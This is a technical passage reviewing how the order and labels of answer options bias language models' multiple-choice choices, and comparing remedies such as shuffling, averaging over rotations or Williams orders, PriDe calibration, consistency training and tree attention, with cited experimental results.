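No published study appears to have tested every combination of the examples' answers and the order of the options in the real question. Afolabi and colleagues came close. They compared examples with mixed answers to examples whose answers were all B, and they tested the all-B examples with the correct answer at B and elsewhere. But they didn't test a set of examples that favoured another position.

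With two options, a full cross needs six prompts for each question. The examples' answers are all first, all last or evenly balanced, and each set of examples comes before both orders of the real options. The preference-gap model can show what to expect. As before, *d* is the language model's preference for option X in log-odds, and *b* is the bonus for coming first. Let *a* be the pull of the examples. If their answers are all first, the total bonus for the first option is *b* + *a*, and if they are all last, it is *b* − *a*. With *d* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, the model predicts:

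| Examples' answers | Bonus for the first option | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Does the most likely choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first | 1.5 | 92% | 38% | yes |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | no |
| All last | −0.5 | 62% | 82% | no |

When the examples' answers are all first, anchoring adds to primacy, and the combined bonus is large enough to reverse the choice. When they are all last, anchoring opposes primacy and, with these numbers, produces a mild recency bias. If *a* and *b* were equal, anchoring and primacy would cancel out in the all-last case, and someone who tested only those examples would find no order effect in a model that had both biases. In a model that already favours the last option, the all-last examples would add to its bias.

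The cross can recover both effects. Half the sum of the bonuses in the top and bottom rows gives *b* = 0.5, and half their difference gives *a* = 1. As a check, the balanced examples should also give a bonus of 0.5. Two more prompts without examples, one for each order, would show whether examples change the choice in some other way, such as by confusing the model and shrinking *d*, as may have happened with MedGemma.

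A question with four options takes 12 prompts, one for each combination of three sets of examples and four rotations of the options. Repeating these prompts with the real question's letters reversed, so that D is at the top and A at the bottom, would show whether the model is copying a label or following a position.

Shuffling only the real options does not remove label anchoring. If every example has the answer A, the model still favors A, and the shuffle only changes which option benefits. Suppose the pull is 3 instead of 1. The model then chooses X 99% of the time when X is at A and 8% of the time when it is at B, so it almost always answers A. A majority vote over both orders would usually give each option one vote. Reducing the pull itself requires changing the examples.

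### Balancing and reordering the examples

One simple change is to shuffle the options within each example until every letter is correct equally often. This works only if the number of examples is a multiple of the number of options. Neither MedGemma's three examples nor the five used by Li and colleagues could be balanced across four letters.

The last example's label can still affect the model's choice, as it did in GPT-3. If four examples have the answers A, B, C and D, rotating them through all four orders puts each letter first once and last once. A developer can use a different rotation for each question, which spreads the effect across the letters, or ask each question under all four rotations and combine the answers. Rotating the question's own options through four orders as well takes 16 prompts per question.

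There is little evidence on how well averaging over example orders or balancing the examples' labels works. Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-8B's ratings over several orders of the examples, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. They could not report a flip rate for the averaged ratings because averaging merged the versions they would have needed to compare. Li and colleagues conclude that balanced labels may worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters, but report no experiment comparing balanced and unbalanced examples.

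Another option is to use fewer examples. When Wang and colleagues cut the number from five per rating to one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points across several datasets. The share of its answers that changed when the examples were sorted from lowest rating to highest, instead of mixed, fell by 16.8 percentage points, but the share that changed when the scale was reversed rose by 3.4 points. Removing the examples raised accuracy by 7.1 points and eliminated anchoring, though it made the model still more sensitive to the reversed scale. Removing them would not suit every model, because most of those Li and colleagues tested were more accurate with examples when they answered directly.

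A developer can also train a model to resist misleading prompts. Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary questions with written reasoning, then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct. They fine-tuned the model to give its original response despite the suggestion. This method, *bias-augmented consistency training*, uses the model's own responses to prompts without the suggestion, so it doesn't require correct answers.

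The training used only suggestions from users, but it also reduced the influence of examples. In one test, the prompt included the real question as a solved example with a wrong answer. This made GPT-3.5 choose that answer 36 points more often before training and 10 points more often afterwards. For the black squares, the effect fell from 52 points to 21. Learning to ignore cues explains only part of the improvement, because fine-tuning on ordinary prompts alone reduced the effect to 28 points for the solved example and 34 for the squares.

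The same training hardly changed the effect of option order. When GPT-3.5 compared two replies, swapping them changed its choice 51% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt with reordered options contains no misleading text to ignore. Their method also needs an unbiased version of the prompt to learn from. A developer can create one by deleting a misleading example or suggestion, but a list of options always has an order.

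## Shuffling the options and averaging over orders

Randomly shuffling the options once per question keeps position from favoring any option in a total over many choices, such as a test score or the number of calls each tool receives. Making each single choice independent of the order is a separate aim, which one shuffle doesn't achieve.

Suppose a model prefers option X to option Y by a gap *d* of 0.5 in log-odds, and being listed first gives an option a bonus *b* of 1. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option. If a program shuffles the two options before each request, the model chooses each about half the time, and the results don't show its preference for X.

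Shuffling makes even the total score fair only on average. In a shuffled test of 100 four-option questions, the number of questions whose correct answer is A has a standard deviation of about 4, so a model that always answers A could easily score anywhere from 17% to 33%. Assigning exactly 25 correct answers to each letter removes this variation and has no downside.

Stabilising each choice requires *aggregation*, which means asking the same question under several orders and combining the answers.

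### Choosing the orders

The number of passes through the model depends on the set of orders:

| Method | Passes for *K* options | Passes for four options | Is each option in each position equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 1 | 1 | Only on average over many questions |
| The list and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Only if *K* is 2 |
| Several random orders | Any number | Any number | Only on average |
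| All rotations | *K* | 4 | Yes |
| All orders | *K*! | 24 | Yes |

With two options, reversing the list, rotating it and using every order all amount to swapping the options. With longer lists these methods differ, and using every order takes more runs. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify their own answer among those written by up to five models. They used every order when there were two answers, but drew 30 orders at random for each question when there were three or five. *Maya a1* rotates lists of up to five options and uses six random orders for lists of twelve.

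### Three ways to combine the answers

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which needs only the model's final answers. If the label probabilities are available, a program can instead average each option's probability or log-probability over the orders. Averaging log-probabilities picks the same option as multiplying the probabilities.

In the example with X and Y, the vote is a tie, since each option wins once. X has a probability of 82% when it is first and 38% when it is second, so its average is 60% and X wins. Averaging the log-odds works even better here, because the bonus helps X once and hurts it once:

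$$\frac{(d+b)+(d-b)}{2} = d$$

The same cancellation works for longer lists if the model adds a fixed bonus to each option's logit that depends only on its letter. Across all rotations, each option appears once under each letter, so the bonuses add up to the same total for every option, and the averaged logits differ only because of content. Averaging probabilities cancels the bonuses only approximately, and taking a vote ignores how close each choice was.

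### Flashlights in a power failure

*Bits or permutations?*, a study by three Intel researchers, gives an example with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The question is which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The four options are flashlights and extra batteries; hats and sunscreen; raincoats and umbrellas; and insect spray and jackets.

The researchers also tested compressed copies of the model, with the weights rounded from 16 bits to fewer. The original model chose the flashlights under all four rotations. The 4-bit copy answered A every time, so it was right only when the flashlights were at A. But when they averaged its probabilities over the four rotations, the flashlights came out highest at 38%, against 24% for the next option.

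The probabilities for the separate orders below are invented to match those two averages, and they show how this can happen:

| Option at A | Flashlights | Hats | Raincoats | Insect spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashlights | **60%** | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| Hats | 31% | **45%** | 12% | 12% |
| Raincoats | 29% | 18% | **40%** | 13% |
| Insect spray | 32% | 17% | 14% | **37%** |
| Average | **38%** | 24% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

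The option in position A gets a large boost. In other positions, the flashlights still get about 30%, while the other options fall to between 12% and 18%. Each option gets the boost once, so the average shows the difference due to content. A majority vote would have tied, because each option won once.

The researchers picked this question by a rule that required the average to be right where most single orders were wrong, so it illustrates the mechanism but says nothing about how often it works. For that, they ran 1,200 questions from four tests:

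| Model | Bits per weight | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, four orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 54.8% | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64% | 31% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 25.4% | 26.0% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 71.2% | 28% | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 66.8% | 34% | 19% |

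Averaging over orders raised the accuracy of the uncompressed 0.6B model by 5.3 points and cut its flip rate by more than half. It helped the 4-bit copy more, because that copy had a much stronger bias towards A. It barely helped the 3-bit copy, which was guessing and so had no preference for content to recover.

The flip rate here is measured over pairs of orders, and the second order in each pair always comes from the reversed list. Rotating the list cannot change answers that are already averaged over all four rotations, so a test that used only rotations would give them a flip rate of zero. Starting from the reversed list still changed 19% of the 0.6B model's averaged answers.

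For the uncompressed models, most of the benefit came from adding a second order, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. The 4-bit copy of the smaller model still improved with the fourth order, from 44.5% to 47.8%. A strong bias towards one letter cancels fully only when every option has appeared under that letter.

The three rules for combining answers gave similar accuracy but different stability. For that 4-bit copy, the flip rate after four orders was 33% with a vote, 31% with average probabilities and 27% with average log-probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities gave the lowest flip rate for every copy that was not simply guessing.

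### Multiplying an order by its reverse

Two passes can remove much of the effect of order if the second uses the reversed list. The *reversal product* method multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then picks the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues worked out which letter preferences this removes.

Reversing a four-option list swaps the options at A and D and the options at B and C, so across the two orders each option gets the bonuses of either A and D or B and C. If the bonuses fall steadily from A to D, say 3, 1, −1 and −3, both pairs add up to zero and the preference disappears. But if the model favours A alone, with bonuses of 3, −1, −1 and −1, the bonuses for A and D add up to 2 and those for B and C to −2, so the options that started at A and D keep an advantage.

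Ok and colleagues checked this by adding artificial preferences to the logits of real models. A preference that rose or fell steadily from A to D changed none of the reversal product's answers, while a preference for the outer letters, A and D, kept almost all of its effect. The models' own preferences were mixtures of the two kinds, and on average about half of their spread remained after the reversal.

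They then compared the product with PriDe, using open models and tests with at least three options per question. PriDe estimates a model's label prior on a few questions and divides it out of the model's predictions on the rest. A *rank reversal* is a pair of models whose ranking by accuracy changes with the order of the options.

| Method | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Placement gap | Rank reversals | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with a stable wrong answer |
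|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the product reduced the placement gap by similar amounts, so they would look about equal in a study that reported only this gap. But the product removed about a third of the flips, while PriDe removed almost none. PriDe works on one order at a time and does not link the answer under one order to the answer under another. It lowered the positional skew more than the product did, typically by about a third compared with a quarter. Applying PriDe first and then the product combined most of the benefits, but left as many rank reversals as the product alone.

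As the last column shows, about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping under the product settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across the different orders, so aggregation mostly made an existing mistake consistent. In about two in five of these cases, the model had been wrong under every rotation, so aggregation could do little harm. Accuracy still rose overall, but much less than stability.

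### What rotations leave out

Rotations put every option in every position, but they don't balance the order within each pair of options. In the four rotations of A, B, C, D, option A comes before B three times and after it once. It comes before D once and after it three times, so a general advantage from preceding other options evens out, but an advantage that depends on which option it precedes does not. For example, suppose hats look worse when the model has already read about flashlights. If flashlights come just before hats in the original list, hats will be at that disadvantage in three of the four rotations.

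Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, recommend *Williams orders*, a design from 1949 that statisticians use for experiments. For four options, one such set is:

```
A B D C
B C A D
C D B A
D A C B
```

Each option appears in each position once, as with rotations. But the third list is the first one reversed, and the fourth is the second reversed, so each option comes before every other option in exactly two of the four lists. This set needs no more passes than rotation when the number of options is even, but twice as many when it is odd.

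Yuan and Yuan compared several sets of six orders on questions from MMLU-Pro with six options. The table shows how much of the variation due to order remained in the averaged probabilities of two models from 2026:

| Orders | Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy | Qwen3.8-27B, variation left | Gemma-4-31B, accuracy | Gemma-4-31B, variation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 64.0% | 100% | 69.8% | 100% |
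| Six random orders | 68.3% | 16.6% | 74.1% | 16.5% |
| Six rotations | 68.9% | 13.5% | 75.6% | 11.1% |
| Six Williams orders | 69.6% | 5.2% | 76.5% | 6.6% |

Any six orders gave most of the gain in accuracy, which is large for models of this size. The choice of orders mattered more for stability. Yuan and Yuan repeated each procedure from different starting lists and counted how often the final answer changed. In all seven models they tested, this rate was 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points lower with Williams orders than with rotations. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 9.7% with Williams orders and 14.2% with rotations.

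Williams orders did not clearly make the models more accurate than rotations did. The average gain over the seven models was 0.69 points, which missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The researchers also could not confirm their explanation that rival-dependent advantages cause the difference, although rotation would mathematically preserve those advantages.

The same blind spot affects tests that use rotations, which revealed 86% to 95% of the variation due to order in the seven models.

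With only two passes, reversing the list works better than rotating it. When judging four candidate replies, all five judges in the study gave more stable verdicts with a list and its reverse than with a list and one rotation. The difference was tiny for one judge (36.8% of verdicts changed with the reverse, against 37.3% with the rotation) but substantial for another (38.6% against 47.3%).

### Votes over written answers

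When a commercial model doesn't return probabilities, a vote is often the only way to combine its answers across orders. *PageRecall*, the question-answering system that chose D too often, asked each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation. If all three answers differed, it kept the one from the original order. The vote changed four answers on the 50 test questions, all for the better, raising accuracy from 84% to 92%. Four changes are few, however, and the bias remained, as the system chose D 20 times, down from 22.

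The result also doesn't show that changing the order caused the improvement. The model behind *PageRecall* can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a vote over three identical prompts might have corrected some of the same mistakes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this noise by sending the same comparison to a judge ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten identical verdicts on 82% of the prompts in one order and 76% in the other. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 92.5% in both orders. An experiment on aggregation should therefore compare several orders with the same number of repeats of one order.

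Hanna and Feng ran their models at temperature 0, which limits this noise without removing it. They compared a vote over four rotations with a single pass in which the model reasoned before answering. The figures are for accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | One direct answer | Vote over four direct answers | One answer with reasoning | Vote over four answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
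| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 70.7% |

Voting over direct answers added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. One pass with reasoning did at least as well in every model, and far better in GPT-4.1 mini. Voting helped three of the models more once they reasoned, so the two methods can complement each other. But counting requests understates how much compute reasoning uses, because a chain of thought is much longer than a single letter.

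### Telling the model, or averaging over prompts

An approach that takes less computation is to tell the model that the order means nothing. People often put the best or most important item first, so a model might treat the order as a clue, and might stop if told that the order is random. Brucks and Toubia tested this on GPT-4 with their single-word comparisons. Some prompts ended with "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." Others stated that the user had chosen the order and labels, and the rest included neither statement.

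GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.8% of cases when told that the order was random and 65.0% when told that the user had chosen the order. Its preference for the label B also hardly changed. In Llama 3.1, both statements led the model to favour the second option. If the models were using the order as a clue, an explicit instruction did not stop them.

Aggregating answers across prompts worked better. For each trio of sets in their larger experiment, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer over all 32 versions of the prompt. Because the sets were random, an unbiased model should choose Set 2 over Set 3 about half the time. With the most biased single prompts, the models chose Set 2 every time. Set 2 was the majority answer 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1.

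A coin flip would also pick Set 2 half of the time, as Brucks and Toubia point out, so this result shows an absence of bias but not good judgement. In another experiment, with single words, they used a separate measure of word similarity as a rough answer key, and the combined answers were both more accurate and less biased. They acknowledge that 32 prompts per question may be too many in practice and recommend balancing at least the order and the labels, which takes four prompts when there are two options.

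### What a balanced total hides

Asking every question in both orders puts each option first equally often, but it can make a strong preference look weak. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models prefer products, papers and films described by a language model to those described by a person. They presented every pair in both orders and warned that the totals might still understate the preference.

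In their example, a model takes the first item 80% of the time, whatever it is. In the remaining 20% of cases, it picks the model-written text 90% of the time. Over balanced orders, the first item is model-written in half of the cases, so the total is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

The choices that order decided pull the total towards 50%, as they did when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions.

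Most real biases are milder. GPT-4 chose the first film in 73% of cases. If the choices not decided by order were split evenly between the two positions, order must have decided 46% of all choices. A film preferred in 90% of the remaining choices would then be chosen 72% of the time overall, averaged over both orders.

Dividing the bias out like this gives an upper limit on the model's true preference. Order tends to decide the close cases, so the pairs it didn't decide are probably those on which the model had the strongest preference. Laurito and colleagues therefore write that the real figure "could be as high as 90%". A more informative report would give three numbers for each set of pairs. If the imaginary model always makes the same choice when shown a pair in the same order, it chooses the model-written text in both orders on 18% of pairs, the human text in both orders on 2%, and a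 different text when the order changes on 80%.

### When the orders disagree

A vote over two orders is tied when the answers differ, and the rule for breaking the tie can bring the order effect back. If the rule is to keep the answer from the original list, or to pick the tied option nearest the top of that list, the original order determines the result of every tie. A third order would break a tie between two options, but it would also favour whichever of them has the better position in that order.

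Hanna and Feng avoid this with a rule that depends only on the question and the tied options, so it picks the same winner under every order. That winner is still arbitrary, because the model's choices don't favor one tied option over another. Comparing average probabilities is usually more informative when they are available.

When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the options, "no clear winner" may be the right answer. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that inconsistent verdicts come mostly from pairs of similar quality, and argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often produce them.

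A prompt can offer that answer directly. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* let judges call two summaries equal and sorted each swapped pair into one of four outcomes:

- the judge picks the same summary in both orders;
- it picks the same position in both orders, and so a different summary each time;
- it picks a summary in one order and calls them equal in the other;
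- it calls them equal in both.

Only the first outcome yields a winner. Letting the model call two summaries equal did not guarantee that its other verdicts were reliable. Among the pairs on which GPT-4o-mini picked a summary both times, it chose a different summary the second time on 51.3%, about the rate expected from random choice.

Agreement between orders is also a sign that an answer is right. *Bits or permutations?* compared a random correct answer with a random incorrect one to see which had more agreement among the four orders. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, the correct answer had more agreement about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The model's confidence in a single order was higher for the correct answer only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

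Averaging brought the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. In a single order, the uncompressed 0.6B model gave its top option an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging over four orders, the average probability was 58% and the accuracy was 55%. Software that acts only above a certain probability would therefore make fewer confident mistakes. Disputed cases could go to a person or a stronger model instead, although the study did not test any such policy.

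### When extra passes are worth the cost

Running four orders can take up to four times as much computation as running one, and that computation may improve accuracy more if it is used to run a less compressed model. *Bits or permutations?* found that averaging over orders was the better choice only when the model was already accurate enough. Averaging two orders on a 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B required reading 78% as much weight data as one pass through the original, and accuracy was higher, at 53.6% against 49.4%. But averaging two orders on the 4-bit copy reached only 40.4%, while one pass through an 8-bit copy required reading about as much data and reached 48.7%.

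Averaging over four orders can take less than four times the work of using one. A computer that processes all the orders together reads the weights only once. A program can also start with two orders and run the others only if the answers differ. With the uncompressed 0.6B model, whose answers differ between two orders 42% of the time, this would take about 2.8 passes per question instead of 4. It would miss the questions on which the first two orders give the same wrong answer.

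A single shuffle is enough when only the total matters, as in a survey of thousands of choices or a tool directory meant to treat providers equally. Averaging is more useful when someone will act on each answer and mistakes have serious consequences. Brucks and Toubia say its benefits probably outweigh the cost in hiring and medical diagnosis. The gain is largest when a model has some relevant knowledge but position overrides it, and smallest when the model is nearly always right or is guessing.

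## Correcting the model's lean and building order-invariant models

Averaging over orders needs at least one extra pass for every question. If a model leans towards certain letters or positions by the same amount each time, measuring the lean once and correcting every later answer for it takes less compute. Developers can also change how a model reads its options so that the order of the options cannot affect the choice.

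### Dividing out the label prior

PriDe, the correction by Zheng and colleagues, estimates the label prior from about 5% of the questions and applies it to the rest. It doesn't need the correct answers. It treats the probability of each letter as the product of two parts, one that depends only on the letter and one that depends only on the option beside it:

$$P(\text{letter } i) \propto \text{prior}_i \times \text{content}(\text{option at letter } i)$$

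The first step is to ask each sample question under every rotation of its options. A made-up model might give these probabilities for one sample question:

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| First rotation | 28% | 44% | 22% | 6% |
| Second rotation | 29% | 12% | 47% | 12% |
| Third rotation | 56% | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Geometric mean | 43% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
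| Rescaled to 100% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Each letter has been paired with each option once, so the options' content has contributed equally to all four columns, and the remaining differences come from the letters. PriDe takes the geometric mean of each column, which amounts to averaging the log-probabilities, and rescales the four means to add up to 100%. This gives the prior for one question, and PriDe then averages the priors from all the sample questions. Aggregation instead averages each option's probabilities across the letters.

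Every other question needs only one pass. Suppose the prior stays at 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and the model gets the reversed list about warm hands, where it wrongly chose palm oil:

| Option | Letter | Probability | Divided by the prior | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skin with palm oil | A | 47.4% | 0.95 | 24% |
| skin with lotion | B | 17.4% | 0.87 | 22% |
| dry skin | C | 28.7% | 1.44 | 37% |
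| wet skin | D | 6.4% | 0.64 | 16% |

Dry skin now ranks first. With four options and a 5% sample, the whole procedure takes 1.15 passes per question on average. With 151 options it takes 8.5, because each sample question takes 151 passes.

The method assumes that the lean is the same for every question. Suppose the same model has no lean on another question, where A is correct, and gives options A to D probabilities of 45%, 25%, 15% and 15%. Dividing by the prior cuts A to 20% and raises D to 34%, so the correction makes the model choose a wrong answer when it had originally chosen the right one.

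Zheng and colleagues found some support for the assumption. The estimated prior was nearly the same whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and a prior from one subject area also worked in others, although accuracy fell slightly when the areas were far apart. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two.

*Consider, Then Choose* shows a kind of order effect that PriDe cannot correct. Qwen3-8B chose from lists of 20 options, and the researchers reordered only the options outside its top three. The top three kept their letters and positions, so PriDe would have applied the same correction to them before and after. Yet 15.3% of the answers changed, almost as many as when the researchers shuffled the whole list (17.8%). This may be why Ok and colleagues found that PriDe made the changing answers less skewed but stopped very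 few of them from changing.

### Training on shuffled options

A developer can also shuffle the options each time a question appears in training. Position then doesn't predict which option is correct, so training doesn't encourage the model to rely on it. But the model still receives the positions as input, and its answers may still depend on them.

*Maya a1* tested this on Laya, an open decision model with 421 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples with and without shuffling, then presented 951 test questions in several orders. They also gave each version twelve options with identical descriptions and compared the probabilities of the most and least favoured positions.

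| Version of Laya | Questions whose answer changed | Average accuracy | Most favoured position against least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 to 1 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which taught Laya the kinds of question in the test. The contribution of shuffling is less certain than it appears from the table. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the share of changed answers averaged 8.5% with shuffling and 11.3% without, and the two ranges overlapped. Laya's lean between identical options was also stronger after training with shuffling than after fixed-order training. The correct answers were already spread evenly over the positions in the training data,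 so even fixed-order training did little to encourage a preference for any position.

The parallel layout in the last row changes how Laya reads the options, and it did far more than shuffling.

### Encoding each option separately

One way to make the order irrelevant is to process the question and each option in separate passes. The model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and scores an option by comparing its vector with the question's. An option's position in the list doesn't affect its vector. A program can also store the vectors and reuse them, which could save computation when the options are thousands of tools that stay the same between requests. Jeva, a decision model from October 2026, works this way.

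Separate encoding has a drawback, because the model processes each option without access to the question. Liu and colleagues found that this did the most harm on questions containing a negation. On 205 such questions, a model with separate encoding was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary decision model with the same training data. Asked which option does not belong in the family of electromagnetic waves, the model with separate encoding chose X-rays instead of sound. X-rays fit the topic better, and the vector for "X-rays" could not reflect the "not" in the question.

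The method also confused options that differ in one important word. When a user asked a voice assistant to "check if alarm is set for six am", the model chose the category for setting an alarm instead of the one for asking about an alarm. Separate encoding was less accurate than the ordinary model on six of seven tests. The exception was BANKING77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, where separate encoding was 90.6% accurate and the ordinary model was 88.9% accurate.

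### Tree attention

*Tree attention* lets every option draw on the question while hiding the options from each other. They become parallel branches of a shared trunk, and a read-out token at the end can draw on all of them. For the two-option question about warm hands, the layout might look like this:

| Tokens | Position numbers | Can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| question | 1 to 7 | question |
| "dry skin" | 8 and 9 | question, "dry skin" |
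| "wet skin" | 8 and 9 | question, "wet skin" |
| read-out token | 10 | everything |

Within each text, a token still attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The design needs both of its changes to an ordinary model, the new attention mask and the new position numbers. The mask stops "wet skin" from drawing on "dry skin". But if the position numbers continued from one option to the next, "wet skin" would be at 8 and 9 when listed first and at 10 and 11 when listed second, so its hidden state could still depend on the order. Starting every option at the same number removes this difference.

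Let *x* be the question and *a* an option. Under this mask, the hidden state at the end of the option depends on nothing else:

$$h_a = f(x, a)$$

The read-out token takes a weighted sum over all the tokens. Each weight depends on a token's state and position number, neither of which changes when the options are reordered. Reordering therefore only changes the order in which the model adds the same terms, so the read-out state stays the same in every layer. The probabilities depend only on how similar the read-out state is to each option's state, so each option keeps the same probability in any order.

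As with the design by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the proof fails if reordering changes an option's letter, so Liu and colleagues mark every option with the same pair of tags. Because computers round numbers, adding the same terms in another order can still change the last digits. With 16-bit numbers, this changed the answer in at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and with 32-bit numbers it never did.

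In an ordinary model, a later option's hidden states can contain a comparison with earlier options. Tree attention prevents this, which makes an option such as "none of the above" difficult to handle, because whether the other options are wrong can be computed only at the read-out token.

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) warns that if a model's original training let options interact, adding a mask later to block this makes the model worse at weighing them against each other. Its remedy is to train a small set of added weights with the mask in place and keep the original weights unchanged. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses the mask in both training and operation, and also hides separate questions in the same request from each other.

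### Ten decision models in their worst order

Liu and colleagues measured how much the order of options reduces accuracy in eight open decision models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and in two commercial ones, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. They compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy over a balanced set of orders.

On MMLU-Pro, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy. Mammoth, the largest open model, lost the least, falling from 77.3% to 66.9%. Jev fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and the Decisions API fell from 56.2% to 35.1%.

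Longer lists caused larger losses. For CLINC150, Liu and colleagues used the same 200 requests throughout and only added wrong options. The Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. The table shows the losses in percentage points:

| Model | 4 options | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 38.2 | 47.8 |
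| Jev | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Mammoth | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

These figures exaggerate the growth, because the tests used more orders for longer lists. With all 151 options, switching from one order to another changed the Decisions API's answer 13.5% of the time and Jev's 5.4% of the time. Some of Jev's changes may be noise, since *Consider, Then Choose* reports that Jev can return different probabilities for identical requests.

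*Consider, Then Choose* shuffled every list only once, whatever its length, and the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed on banking requests still rose from 4.7% with 2 options to 17.0% with 20. The paper attributes this rise to uncertainty. When the model scored each option alone, the share of questions without a clear favourite rose from 7% to 24% as the lists grew.

Liu and colleagues also tested how order effects add up over the steps of web page tasks from Mind2Web. At each step, a model picked one of ten page elements, and a task counted as successful only if every choice so far was right. In the worst order, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate after one step and 53.8% after five. Eight of the ten models kept less than half after five steps. After ten steps, nine of the models had made different sequences of choices under two different orders more than half the time.

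In this test, one mistake could not cause the next, because the prompt at each step listed the correct earlier actions. The losses are about what an independent risk at each step would produce, since 0.888 to the fifth power is 0.55. An agent in real use that clicks on the wrong element then faces a different page, which could make the damage larger, or smaller if the agent notices and goes back.

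### Eight remedies on one model

To compare remedies, Liu and colleagues trained a baseline decision model from Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 questions from 48 public sources, with the options shuffled so that the correct answers were spread evenly across all positions. They then applied eight methods to this baseline or trained variants of it on the same data.

The accuracy figures in the table are averages over MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MASSIVE (60 categories of voice commands), the three tests that contributed no training questions. The last column gives the median time per question on CLINC150, a different test with 151 options.

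| Method | Average accuracy | Loss in the worst order | Pairs of orders that disagree | Time with 151 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.5% | 12.4 points | 17.7% | 41 ms |
| PriDe, applied to positions | 59.6% | 14.1 | 18.1% | not timed |
| Separate temperature for each position | 59.6% | 12.5 | 17.7% | not timed |
| Shuffled training, 2 rounds | 58.7% | 11.8 | 16.7% | not timed |
| Shuffled training, 4 rounds | 57.1% | 12.0 | 16.1% | not timed |
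| Average of 2 random orders | 60.0% | 8.6 | 12.4% | 81 ms |
| Average of 8 random orders | 60.5% | 4.4 | 6.8% | 268 ms |
| Average of all rotations | 60.5% | 5.0 | 7.0% | 4,785 ms |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 60.3% | 0 | 0% | 2,768 ms |
| Separate encoding | 48.8% | 0 | 0% | 170 ms |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 58.6% | 0 | 0% | 44 ms |
| Tree attention, trained | 59.0% | 0 | 0% | 44 ms |

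The two corrections at the top did not help. One was PriDe, and the other gave each position its own temperature, fitted on questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the baseline's order effects differ from question to question, so a single correction per position cannot fix them.

But the balanced training data left little shared lean for PriDe to remove, which made this a hard test for it. PriDe may help more when a model strongly prefers one letter. It also had to estimate up to 151 numbers from very few questions. Most of the harm from PriDe occurred on the three smallest tests, where a 5% sample contains only 10 or 15 questions.

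A similar problem arose when the researchers combined rotations with a correction for position. On MASSIVE, the loss in the worst order was 3.9 points with rotations alone and 11.7 points with the correction added. Estimating the correction from more data eliminated this increase.

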